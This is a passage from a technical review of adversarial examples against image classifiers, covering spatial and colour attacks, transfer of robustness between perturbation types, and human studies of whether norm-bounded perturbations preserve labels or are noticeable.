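L_flow(f) = Σ_p Σ_q √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

If two neighbouring pixels move by (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.1), their term is √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.22. If both move by the same vector, the term is zero. The attack therefore penalises uneven movement instead of large changes in pixel values, and the weight τ sets how heavily. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the method with a fixed limit on total variation and notes that a flow that moves every pixel alike has zero total variation. Such a limit alone would not ensure similarity, because it would allow a shift that moves the object out of the picture.

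The attack, which moves pixels, fooled ordinary CIFAR-10 models on about 99% of images. Against two models trained on PGD examples with ε = 8, it succeeded on 49.2% and 31.6% of images, while Carlini and Wagner's attack, held inside the l_∞ ball, succeeded on 21.4% and 13.9%. The training therefore protected much less against moving pixels than against Carlini and Wagner's attack. This does not show that moving pixels is inherently more effective, because the two attacks have no common budget.

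The two spatial attacks seem to exploit different weaknesses. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that flow-based attacks mostly rearrange pixels within small regions, especially where colours change sharply, and rarely alter the overall shape.

### Shifting colours

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changed the colours of an image's pixels without moving them. They described each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue components). The attack adds the same number to every pixel's hue and a second number to every pixel's saturation, and keeps the value unchanged.

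The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of hue and saturation shifts and leaves brightness unchanged. The hue can move anywhere on the hue wheel from the first try, while the range for saturation starts at zero and widens after each failure, which keeps the change in saturation small. Moving a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) a third of the way round the wheel makes it pure green (0, 1, 0). Its saturation and brightness stay the same, but its l_∞ distance from the original is 1.

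The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.6% to 5.7%, and a single random hue change fooled it on more than 14% of images. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell to 8.4%, while such a network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD inside the l_∞ ball.

### Whether people find the images similar

Engstrom and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that their images look similar to people. Few would question this for a shift of three pixels, but a rotation of 30° tilts the object and leaves black corners, and Hosseini and Poovendran remark that such images may look unnatural. People can presumably still name what is in them, so the rotation results are evidence about changes that preserve the label rather than changes people can't see.

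Hosseini and Poovendran did not test their own images on people either. They relied on psychological research which found that people name objects by shape more than by colour, and they judged the objects in their samples recognisable themselves. Relying on shape is plausible for the trucks and dogs of CIFAR-10, but it would be less safe for lemons and oranges, which are separate classes in ImageNet. In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) call the colour changes easily noticeable and limit a perceptual distance instead.

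Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online participants an original photograph and its altered version side by side for two seconds, and asked which looked more realistic. Over 2,740 trials, participants chose the altered image 47.0% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart. Chance alone would typically shift this figure by about one percentage point, so people probably noticed something, but very little.

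This is good evidence that shifts in pixels' positions can be hard to see. But the images were made to fool an ordinary ImageNet network, and fooling an adversarially trained one might require larger distortions. Xiao and colleagues also report the sizes of the flows for these images, not l_p distances, so it is unclear how many of the images lay outside the usual norm balls.

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and stricter test. They attacked an ImageNet model trained against l_∞ perturbations of 4/255, using kinds of changes that were not part of that training. Three of the attacks, including Hosseini and Poovendran's, alter colours. The other three use diffusion models, which generate images from noise step by step. 346 people, screened for colour-blindness and attention, each rated 50 unaltered and 50 attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely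 real).

| Attack | Type | Success against the model | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran's | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

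Fazlija and colleagues had decided to treat attacked and unaltered images as equivalent if their mean ratings differed by no more than 0.2, but the smallest difference was 1.1. The attack that fooled the model most often also produced the images that people found most obviously altered. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which introduced that attack, had described attacks of this kind as able to make changes that people cannot perceive.

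The conditions favoured detection. The instructions described common ways of modifying images, and participants had to pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Fazlija and colleagues also suggest that a robust model may have forced the attacks to make cruder changes than in the original papers. But unlike Xiao and colleagues' participants, these participants noticed the changes without seeing each altered image beside its original.

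The ratings measure whether people find an image suspicious, not whether they would label it differently. Fazlija and colleagues define an attack as successful only if people still give the image its original label, but their participants never named what they saw. This is a gap for ACA, because it produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

### Whether robustness carries over

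Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, compared five kinds of attack on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Three limit the l_∞, l_2 or l_1 norm. A fourth limits the largest change to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to encode an image. The fifth, an elastic deformation similar to Xiao and colleagues' flow, sets a hard limit on the displacements before smoothing. Each kind had six or seven budgets, for a total of 32 attacks. The researchers trained models against each kind at a range of budgets and tested every model against all 32 attacks.

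Training against elastic deformations with a budget of 4 or more generally raised accuracy under deformations of that size and lowered it under every other kind of attack. Training against l_2 changes transferred better to other kinds of attack. Compared with l_∞ training, it gave slightly lower accuracy under l_∞ attacks and higher accuracy under all the others.

Kang and colleagues warn that the choice of budgets can decide such comparisons, since an attack looks stronger with larger budgets. They therefore chose ranges of similar strength, from changes that hardly affect training to ones that greatly reduce accuracy or confuse people. The largest changes in each range may therefore alter an image's correct label. Their largest l_2 budget is 4,800 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 18.8 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is close to the change of 19 needed to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple.

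Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, gave exact figures for CIFAR-10. They used budgets of 4/255 for l_∞ and about 7.8 for l_1, and the same rotations and shifts as Engstrom and colleagues. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

| Trained against | Unaltered | l_∞ | l_1 | Rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
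| l_∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| l_1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | 82.5% |
| l_∞ and l_1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – |
| l_∞, rotation and shift | 93.1% | 69.6% | – | 75.2% |

Robustness carried over well from l_1 to l_∞ but poorly in the other direction. It hardly carried over at all between l_∞ changes and rotations, which suggests that a high score inside an l_∞ ball predicts very little about how a model will handle rotated images.

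### Adding transformations to the permitted set

One obvious response is to enlarge the permitted set S to include rotations, colour shifts and other changes that people disregard, and then train on the larger set. The min–max formula for adversarial training allows this because it does not require S to be a norm ball.

Training on altered images works fairly well against a single kind of change. Engstrom and colleagues first added random rotations and shifts to ordinary training. Accuracy under the grid search rose from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random changes to each image raised accuracy under the search to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but took roughly six times as long as ordinary training.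 Hosseini and Poovendran trained a network on colour-shifted images, which raised its accuracy under their attack to 69.1% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 93.6% to 89.9%. They expected it to remain vulnerable to other kinds of change.

Training a model to resist several kinds of change at once is harder than training it to resist one. For each training image, Tramèr and Boneh generated one adversarial example of each kind and trained on the one with the highest loss. The last two rows of the table show the resulting models. If the attacker can choose the more damaging kind for each image, the model trained against l_∞ and l_1 keeps 61.1% accuracy, and the one trained against l_∞ and rotations keeps 65.7%. If learning to resist one kind did not interfere with resisting the other, these figures could have reached 66.2% and 71.0%. For each pair, that is the lower of the accuracies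 achieved by the two models trained against a single kind.

On handwritten digits, the conflict between norms was worse. Models trained against a single norm kept 91.1% accuracy under l_∞ attacks, 78.5% under l_1 and 71.8% under l_2, but a model trained against all three kept only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them. It had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which blocks small l_∞ changes. An l_1 or l_2 attack can still push a few pixels over the threshold, but the attacks used in training missed most such changes because the gradient below the threshold is zero, a problem called gradient masking.

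Tramèr and Boneh proved that the conflict is unavoidable in some tasks. Their example has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the weak features sum to about +300 or −300, with a standard deviation of 100, so the sign of the sum matches the label 99.9% of the time.

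An l_∞ attack that changes every feature by 0.06 reverses this sum but cannot flip the strong feature. An l_1 attack with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but hardly affects the sum. A classifier can resist the first attack by relying on the strong feature, or the second by relying on the sum, but no classifier resists both. Its error averaged over the two attacks is always at least one half, which is no better than giving every input the same label. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for l_∞ changes and rotations, because a rotation can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. They acknowledge that real images are far more complicated, so the theorem explains how a conflict can arise but does not prove that it must arise in image classifiers.

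Even a model that resists each kind of change on the list may fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split one budget between two kinds, for example by using half the permitted rotation and shift, then half the permitted l_∞ change. This reduced the jointly trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%, and the corresponding digit model's from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing l_∞ and l_1 changes reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

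The computation needed for their training grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change, and the list of kinds keeps growing. *Natural Color Fool* describes attacks that borrow the texture of another image, enhance edges or combine photographic filters, and *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) mentions one that distorts positions and pixel values together. Each new kind also needs its own limit, and the method doesn't determine whether a rotation should stop at 30° or 40°. Some attacks are hard to add to the list because they are hard to specify mathematically. Kang and colleagues give the examples of fake eyeglasses, adversarial stickers and 3D-printed objects. They recommend testing defences on several kinds and sizes of change, but concede that perhaps no such set covers everything a model will meet in practice.

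## Experiments in which people label images inside the ball

Researchers can test whether a norm bound preserves labels by showing people altered images and asking what they depict. Sharif and colleagues did this in three online studies with 399 participants from the United States. Separate groups labelled the originals and the altered versions. If the groups disagree about an image, its two versions cannot look alike. Agreement means the versions are probably similar, though people might still see a difference. The researchers did not ask participants how similar two images looked, because images can resemble each other in many ways and the answers would be hard to interpret.

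Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten labels and rating their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples made only to fool a network, and the third saw misleading images, which were about as close to the originals but were designed to fool people as well. The misleading images are a better test of the bound because a standard attack searches only for images that fool a network and may miss those that would fool a person, even if the ball contains many of them. The attacks targeted the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

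### Digits with a few changed pixels

For l_0, Sharif and colleagues used 75 handwritten digits. A standard l_0 attack, allowed to change up to 15% of the pixels, fooled the network on 68 of them and changed 4.9% of the pixels on average. One of the researchers made the misleading images by editing all 75 digits in a photo editor while watching the network's output, trying to change as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35 of 784.

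Participants correctly labelled 95% of the unaltered digits, 97% of the ordinary adversarial ones and 3% of the misleading ones. Guessing would have given 10%, so people saw a different digit in the misleading images, not just one that was hard to read. They were nearly as confident about it as other participants were about the unaltered digits (4.19 compared with 4.47). The ordinary and misleading images had almost the same average l_0 size, so no l_0 limit could have reliably separated them.

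Jacobsen and colleagues wrote a program that does this kind of redrawing automatically, and Tramèr and colleagues extended the experiment a year later. To alter a digit, the program follows these steps:

1. Take every training image with a different label, leaving out the least typical fifth.
2. Rotate each one by up to 20°, shift it by up to six pixels, slant it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. Keep the version that differs from the original digit in the fewest pixels.
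3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the range, and group them into clusters.
4. Copy each possible combination of clusters onto the original, and use a generative model of digits to pick the most convincing result.

In one of their examples, the closest match to an 8 is a 3, and the differences form three clusters, which gives eight combinations of changes. Only one cluster is needed to turn the 8 into a 3, since the other two just make it look more like that particular 3. Leaving out such unnecessary changes halved the l_0 size on average. The successful images differed from their originals in about 26 pixels, fewer than in Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits.

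The program doesn't use a classifier. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers made one set of altered digits, collected labels for it and tested many models on it. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of those who saw the digit agreed on a new label. For 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, everyone who saw the digit gave the same label, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

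The two papers differ on how often the l_0 alterations succeeded. Jacobsen and colleagues counted 48 successes out of 100 under the 70% rule, along with 34 digits that kept their label and 18 on which people did not agree. But their table lists 55%, and Tramèr and colleagues give 55 as the count under the 70% rule, next to the same 34 and 18, which adds up to 107 instead of 100. Perhaps 55 is the number of digits for which the most common answer was a new label, even if fewer than 70% of people gave it. On either count, the program changed the label of roughly half the digits by altering about 3% of their pixels.

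### Digits under an l_∞ limit

With an l_∞ limit, the program can change every pixel a little but cannot redraw any of them completely. It picks a suitable new digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1, aligns an example of that digit with the original image, and moves each pixel towards the example by at most ε.

Suppose every pixel starts as either black (0) or white (1). At ε = 0.3, strokes found only in the new digit brighten to 0.3, and those found only in the old one fade to 0.7, so the old digit is still much brighter. At ε = 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, and at ε = 0.5 the two digits would be equally bright. A small increase in ε can therefore greatly change what people read. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. The next table shows the share of altered digits to which people gave a new label.

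| How the digits were altered | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| By the program | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

The 21% probably has the same counting problem as the l_0 result, since Jacobsen and colleagues found 14 changed labels out of 100 under the 70% rule at this budget. They also found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others, so it is hard to set a single budget for all digits.

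The program's success rates are lower limits on the share of digits that can lose their label within the budget, because a better program or a person might succeed where it fails, as the hand-made images at ε = 0.4 show. Even the lower figure of 14% is a problem for evaluation, because 0.3 is the usual budget for digits. Mądry and colleagues trained with it, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can break published defences, still treats it as standard.

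### Robust models on the altered digits

One certified defence, a model by Zhang and colleagues, comes with a mathematical proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues ran this model on all 100 digits that their program had altered at ε = 0.4. Its labels matched the original ones for 96% of these digits, but matched people's labels for only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's for 12%.

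The proof is correct, but it concerns the label of the original digit, which no longer fits many of the altered digits. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people only on the digits they had not relabelled, which is about 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The certified model's agreement with people is very close to these figures, so its errors result directly from keeping the same answer, which is what the proof guarantees.

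Tramèr and colleagues then compared several models on the digits that people had relabelled. In the next table, robust accuracy is measured, as usual, against the original labels, and agreement is the share of relabelled digits to which the model gives the same new label as people did. L0-Sparse is a defence designed for l_0 changes. ABS (analysis by synthesis) is a defence built on generative models, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

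| Model | Robust accuracy, l_0 = 25 | Agreement, l_0 | Robust accuracy, l_∞ = 0.3 | Agreement, l_∞ = 0.3 | Agreement, l_∞ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| L0-Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD training, l_∞ | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD training, l_2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 19% |

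The undefended network has no robust accuracy but agrees with people most often in every column. At ε = 0.3, the two models with high robust accuracy did not give any of the relabelled digits the new label people chose. Most models agree with people more often on the digits altered by 0.4, presumably because larger changes are more likely to affect a model's answer too. The samples are small. If the 21% success rate determined which digits were tested at ε = 0.3, the undefended network's 33% amounts to seven digits.

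The undefended network's advantage also depends on which network the researchers chose. In Jacobsen and colleagues' earlier version of the comparison, the undefended network agreed with people on none of the l_∞ images and 54% of the l_0 images, slightly less often on the latter than ABS and the l_∞-trained model. The l_0 figures for the five defended models are the same in both papers, so the undefended network's rise from 54% to 80% must come from using a different network.

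A more controlled comparison in the later paper avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of a single design against PGD, with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and found that those trained with larger budgets matched people's labels for the altered digits less often. This was true even for changes larger than the training budget, to which the networks were not robust. For example, a network trained at ε = 0.2 had only 6% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at recognising digits that people had relabelled after changes of 0.3 or more.

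The researchers tried to reduce this effect by adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack, which should make it harder for a network to rely on accidental regularities in how the digits are drawn and centred. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large l_∞ budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

Tramèr and colleagues studied digits because no other image dataset had models that resisted such large perturbations. They expected the same trade-off to appear in other vision tasks once models became robust enough.

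### Photographs with large budgets

Sharif and colleagues' other two studies used CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 images and 99 participants in each. They guided the attacks with the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. In the l_2 study, they started from an image at a distance of 6 from the original, ran a gradient attack and reset the distance to 6 after every step. They used starting images with a high SSIM to the original for the ordinary adversarial examples and a low SSIM for the misleading images. In the l_∞ study, they ran PGD with ε = 0.1 and adjusted the image after each step to raise or lower its SSIM.

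| Study | Measure | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 = 6 | Accuracy | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_2 = 6 | Confidence | 4.31 | 4.37 | 2.97 |
| l_∞ = 0.1 | Accuracy | 91% | 79% | 36% |
| l_∞ = 0.1 | Confidence | 4.45 | 3.98 | 3.04 |

Under both norms, people were much less accurate on the misleading images than on ordinary adversarial ones made with the same budget, so the budget alone did not determine whether people could still name the object. In the l_2 study, the small difference in accuracy between unaltered and ordinary adversarial images could easily be due to chance. In the l_∞ study, the drop from 91% on unaltered images to 79% on ordinary adversarial ones was statistically significant, even though the researchers had adjusted the adversarial images to look as much like the originals as possible. A standard PGD attack with the same budget does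 not include this adjustment, so it might have reduced accuracy further.

These results differ from those for the hand-edited digits. People were much less confident about the misleading photographs, and still labelled them correctly more often than the 10% expected from guessing. They had to choose one of ten labels even when they could not tell what a photograph showed. Many of these images had probably become hard to recognise without clearly turning into something else. That is enough to show that the budget does not preserve labels, but it is weaker evidence that an attacker can turn one recognisable object into another.

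A more serious objection is that the photograph studies used very large budgets, so they provide little evidence about the smaller ones in current use. For CIFAR-10, a budget of 6 is twelve times the usual l_2 budget, and 0.1 is about three times the usual l_∞ budget. Sharif and colleagues found no published limit for l_2 changes that people cannot see, so they chose 6 by experiment. They took 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues' work. The two budgets allow similar amounts of change overall, since an l_2 perturbation of size 6 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image would change each value by about 0.11. The objection does not apply to the digits, where the hand edits changed no more pixels than the standard attack did.

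Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people, but warned that attacks might then fail to find adversarial examples too. At 8/255, however, AutoAttack still fools the leading CIFAR-10 network on about a fifth of the test images, not counting those the network gets wrong without any attack. Sharif and colleagues also cautioned that they tested only two networks and two datasets. They did not claim that earlier papers' adversarial examples had misled people, since the methods that produced those examples may, for other reasons, have avoided the images in the ball that mislead people.

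### The predicted ceiling at 8/255

The ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted led them to suspect that images were losing their labels at the standard budget. They based the prediction on networks with 6 million to 316 million weights, trained on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the test loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the floor. In the fit, A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

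These values apply to perfectly realistic training images. To account for lower quality, Bartoldson and colleagues used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of synthetic images differs statistically from real ones. They multiplied E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28. A separate straight-line fit converts loss to robust accuracy:

accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496·L

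Their best network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples, some of them repeats. At an FID of 1.65, that of their best image generator, the three terms of the loss are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The predicted accuracy is about 74%, close to the measured 73.71%. If the network and dataset could grow without limit but the images were no more realistic, only the 0.56 would remain and accuracy would level off near 84%. With perfect images, the remaining loss would fall to 0.48 and the accuracy limit would rise to about 90%.

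Progress towards either limit would be slow. Because β is so small, halving the second term takes about twenty times as many images.

The 90% figure is approximate. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula to networks trained on images of every quality they had. It gives a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to a limit of about 87% under the same conversion. The conversion also uses accuracy under a PGD attack, which tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. Both formulas extrapolate far beyond the networks the researchers trained.

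A floor in the fitted loss could have more than one cause. Some of the attacked test images may no longer match their original labels, which would make perfect accuracy impossible. The network design or the training method could also limit accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues also applied the ten-step PGD attack used in training to a test image of a horse, and the result could pass for a dog, a horse or a mixture of the two. If the attack does the same to training images, a network may learn labels that people would consider wrong.

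### People's labels at 8/255

To find out whether attacks changed images so much that their original labels no longer fit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The network misclassified about 630 of these even without an attack. Three members of the research group labelled all the attacked versions and then the clean ones, marking their confidence in each answer as low or higher. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images, also labelled the attacked versions.

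The three people's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network had withstood the attack. Under that assumption, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, which implies that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images correctly.

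This estimate is close to the predicted ceiling, but it includes mistakes people would have made without any attack. If the 25% drop is in percentage points, people labelled about 89% of the clean versions correctly, so about 300 of their roughly 950 mistakes would have happened anyway. The attack then accounts for about 650 mistakes, or 6.5% of the test set rather than nearly 10%. The assumption about the other 7,371 images biases the estimate in the opposite direction. If people mislabelled only 2% of those, their overall accuracy would drop to 89%.

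Bartoldson and colleagues also classed an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers, including GPT-4, gave it the original label, or if one person did so with higher confidence. They required higher confidence from a single person because an unsure person can be right by luck. They counted the remaining 727 images, about 7% of the test set, as invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The attack seemed to have added features of birds, deer or dogs to them. The other invalid images did not clearly show any object.

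Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. So the standard test makes the network look worse than it is. But the network still fails on 1,902 valid images, so most of its errors at this budget are real. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is not quite fair, because the attacker used the network's gradients to find its weaknesses and didn't look for weaknesses in people.

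The study also had only three participants, all from the team whose network was being tested. They knew from the instructions that the images were perturbed, which may have affected how they looked at the images. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add to the evidence.

Even if the three people's labels are typical, 7% is not an estimate of the share of test images that could lose their label within the budget. AutoAttack searched for images that the network gets wrong, and the people labelled only the images on which it succeeded. A search for images that mislead people, like Sharif and colleagues' SSIM attacks, might find many more. Such a search could also help settle whether 8/255 is safe for most CIFAR-10 images, which Sharif and colleagues left open because they used larger budgets.

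Later evidence at this budget is mostly anecdotal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes showing two attacked images to a lecture audience in Switzerland. The images came from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, and the attack had stayed within 8/255. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. Fort, who helped develop the defence under attack, reports that such cases were not rare but gives no count, and two selected images with a short list of answers cannot show how common they are.

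The same note describes a mistake in another team's reported break of the defence. Their program clipped each round of the attack relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. Each round stayed within 8/255 of its own starting point, so the total change over 20 rounds could reach 160/255. The team confirmed the mistake. A study of whether people still give images their original label at a given budget has to check that the finished images are within that budget.

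### Why attacks on robust networks change labels more often

The images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study came from an attack on an unusually robust network, which probably made them more misleading to people. A gradient attack makes the changes that raise the loss fastest. An ordinary network responds strongly to faint patterns that mean nothing to people, so the attack can use those and leave the object recognisable. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to such patterns. To fool it within the same budget, the attack has to change something the network still relies on, which people are more likely to rely on too.

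The attacked images fit this explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues saw changes to edges, textures and colours in the important parts of the picture, and one labeller commented that an attack could blur part of an object into the background. They also cite an experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in which adversarial images misled people more easily if the attacked network had first been made robust.

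Another reason is that a robust network fails on fewer images. An attack can fool an ordinary network on nearly every photograph, but a robust network gets most of the clear ones right, so photographs that are unclear or resemble another class make up a larger share of its failures. The 727 invalid images are 7% of the test set but 28% of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues' network got wrong. A budget that appears safe in attacks on ordinary networks therefore needs to be checked again when networks become more robust.

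Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account of the difference between ordinary and robust networks. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class, such as "cat", a probability above 0.9. After collecting many such images, they estimated the number of independent directions in which the images varied:

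d = (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_n)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_n²)

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of n perpendicular directions. If the variance is the same in three directions and zero in the others, d is 3. If it is 9 in one direction, 1 in another and zero in the rest, d is about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one direction.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. The images that the network confidently classifies as cats therefore spread out in almost every direction, and some are likely to lie very close to any given photograph of a dog. An attacker can change the dog photograph into one of these images without adding anything that looks like a cat. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated this with a simplified model in which the set of "cat" images is an ellipsoid. As the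 ellipsoid's dimension rose from very low to the maximum, the average squared distance to it from a random image fell from about 500 to about 50.

They then compared 18 networks. Those with lower values of d tended to have higher robust accuracy, and images tended to lie further from those networks' sets of confident examples. The explanation predicts both results, but a correlation does not prove that the lower dimension causes the robustness.

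Even the most robust networks in the comparison had far higher dimensions than real photographs. Their confident examples began to match human perception only for the few classes with the lowest dimensions. An attack on a robust network can therefore still find many changes that affect the network's answer but not people's. This would explain why people still gave most of the images that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network their original label.

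## Experiments on what people notice and what sways them

The labelling experiments don't show whether people notice the changes. Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested this separately in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* by having people strengthen a perturbation step by step until they first saw a difference. Other researchers have tested whether a perturbation can influence people's answers even when they still recognise the picture.

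### A threshold that could fail

Sen and colleagues turned the assumption behind norm bounds into a testable hypothesis. It holds that, for some value of p shared by all images, each image x has a threshold r(x) such that a typical observer sees a difference between x and its altered version exactly when ‖δ‖_p is at least r(x). This threshold is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change that an observer reports seeing. The hypothesis is easier to satisfy than one that fixes p in advance or sets the same threshold for every image.

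If the hypothesis is true, all the just noticeable versions of an image are equally far from it in the right norm. To test this without knowing p or the thresholds, the researchers used perturbations of a simple form. They chose s of the image's values and moved each one by the same number of levels, a, upwards if it was below 128 and downwards otherwise. For any finite p above zero, the size of such a perturbation is

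‖δ‖_p = (s·a^p)^(1/p) = a·s^(1/p)

and its l_∞ size is simply a. Two perturbations that change the same number of values by the same amount are therefore equal in every norm, and people should start to notice both at the same strength.

The test images were photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. For each, the researchers prepared ten perturbations that participants could make stronger or weaker. Eight had the simple form and changed 1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203 values, in patterns such as scattered dots, a central rectangle or a patch around the animal's eyes. The other two followed the FGSM and PGD perturbations for Inception v3.

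Participants started from the original image and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the perturbation one step at a time. They submitted the image when it looked just noticeably different. They could step back as far as the original, and could give up on a simple perturbation if they still had not seen it at a = 128.

The researchers recruited 68 people online and kept the data from 42. Four of the 34 trials were attention checks, in which heavy noise suddenly appeared at step 20. They excluded anyone who stopped before step 18 or after step 22 in any of these checks, so the remaining participants were probably more careful than ordinary viewers.

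### Equal in every norm, but not equally visible

The decisive test compared two perturbations of the cat picture. Both changed 288 red values, but one scattered them at random over the picture and the other concentrated them around the eyes. People noticed the scattered changes at a median strength of 62 and the changes around the eyes at 37. At those strengths, the scattered perturbation was about 1.7 times as large as the other in every norm from l_1 to l_∞. If strength alone determined what people notice, a gap this wide would arise by chance in about one experiment in 100,000.

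By the symmetry argument, a norm does not depend on where a change falls, but what people notice evidently does. It also depends on how the change is spread across colours. On the panda, the researchers compared changing 288 red values in 288 random pixels with changing all three colour values in 96 random pixels. The median strengths were 57.5 and 31 respectively, so people were more sensitive when all the colours of a pixel changed together.

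In a third test on the panda, people noticed a change to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels at a median strength of 6, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, although the second perturbation includes all of the first. This contradicts the formula in another way, because a·s^(1/p) grows with s, so changing more values should make a perturbation easier to notice. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

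These results are evidence against the norm for every value of p at once. The researchers also tested the common norms individually, with very different perturbations. The next table gives the median size, on the scale from 0 to 255, at which people noticed each perturbation. If the norm predicted visibility, the two sizes in a row would be about the same.

| Norm | Image | First perturbation | Median size | Second perturbation | Median size |
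|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | Panda | FGSM | 1,068,581 | 96 random pixels, all colours | 8,928 |
| l_2 | Macaw | PGD | 1,049 | Whole picture, simple form | 4,402 |
| l_∞ | Cat | 8×12 rectangle | 35 | 101×101 square | 12 |

The l_1 sizes differ by a factor of about 120. The l_0 count stays the same when the same pixels are altered more strongly, so it cannot explain why people notice the change at one strength and miss it at another.

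The l_1 figure for FGSM also gives a rough idea of the budget at which the attack becomes visible. FGSM changes nearly every value by the same amount, so dividing the l_1 figure of 1,068,581 by the image's 268,203 values gives a change of about 4 per value. The median participant therefore saw the change to the panda at roughly ε = 4 out of 255. This is compatible with Kurakin and colleagues' impression of slight noise at budgets up to 16, but not with a claim that the change is invisible under these conditions. Stepping back and forth between versions makes a faint change much easier to see than in a single image.

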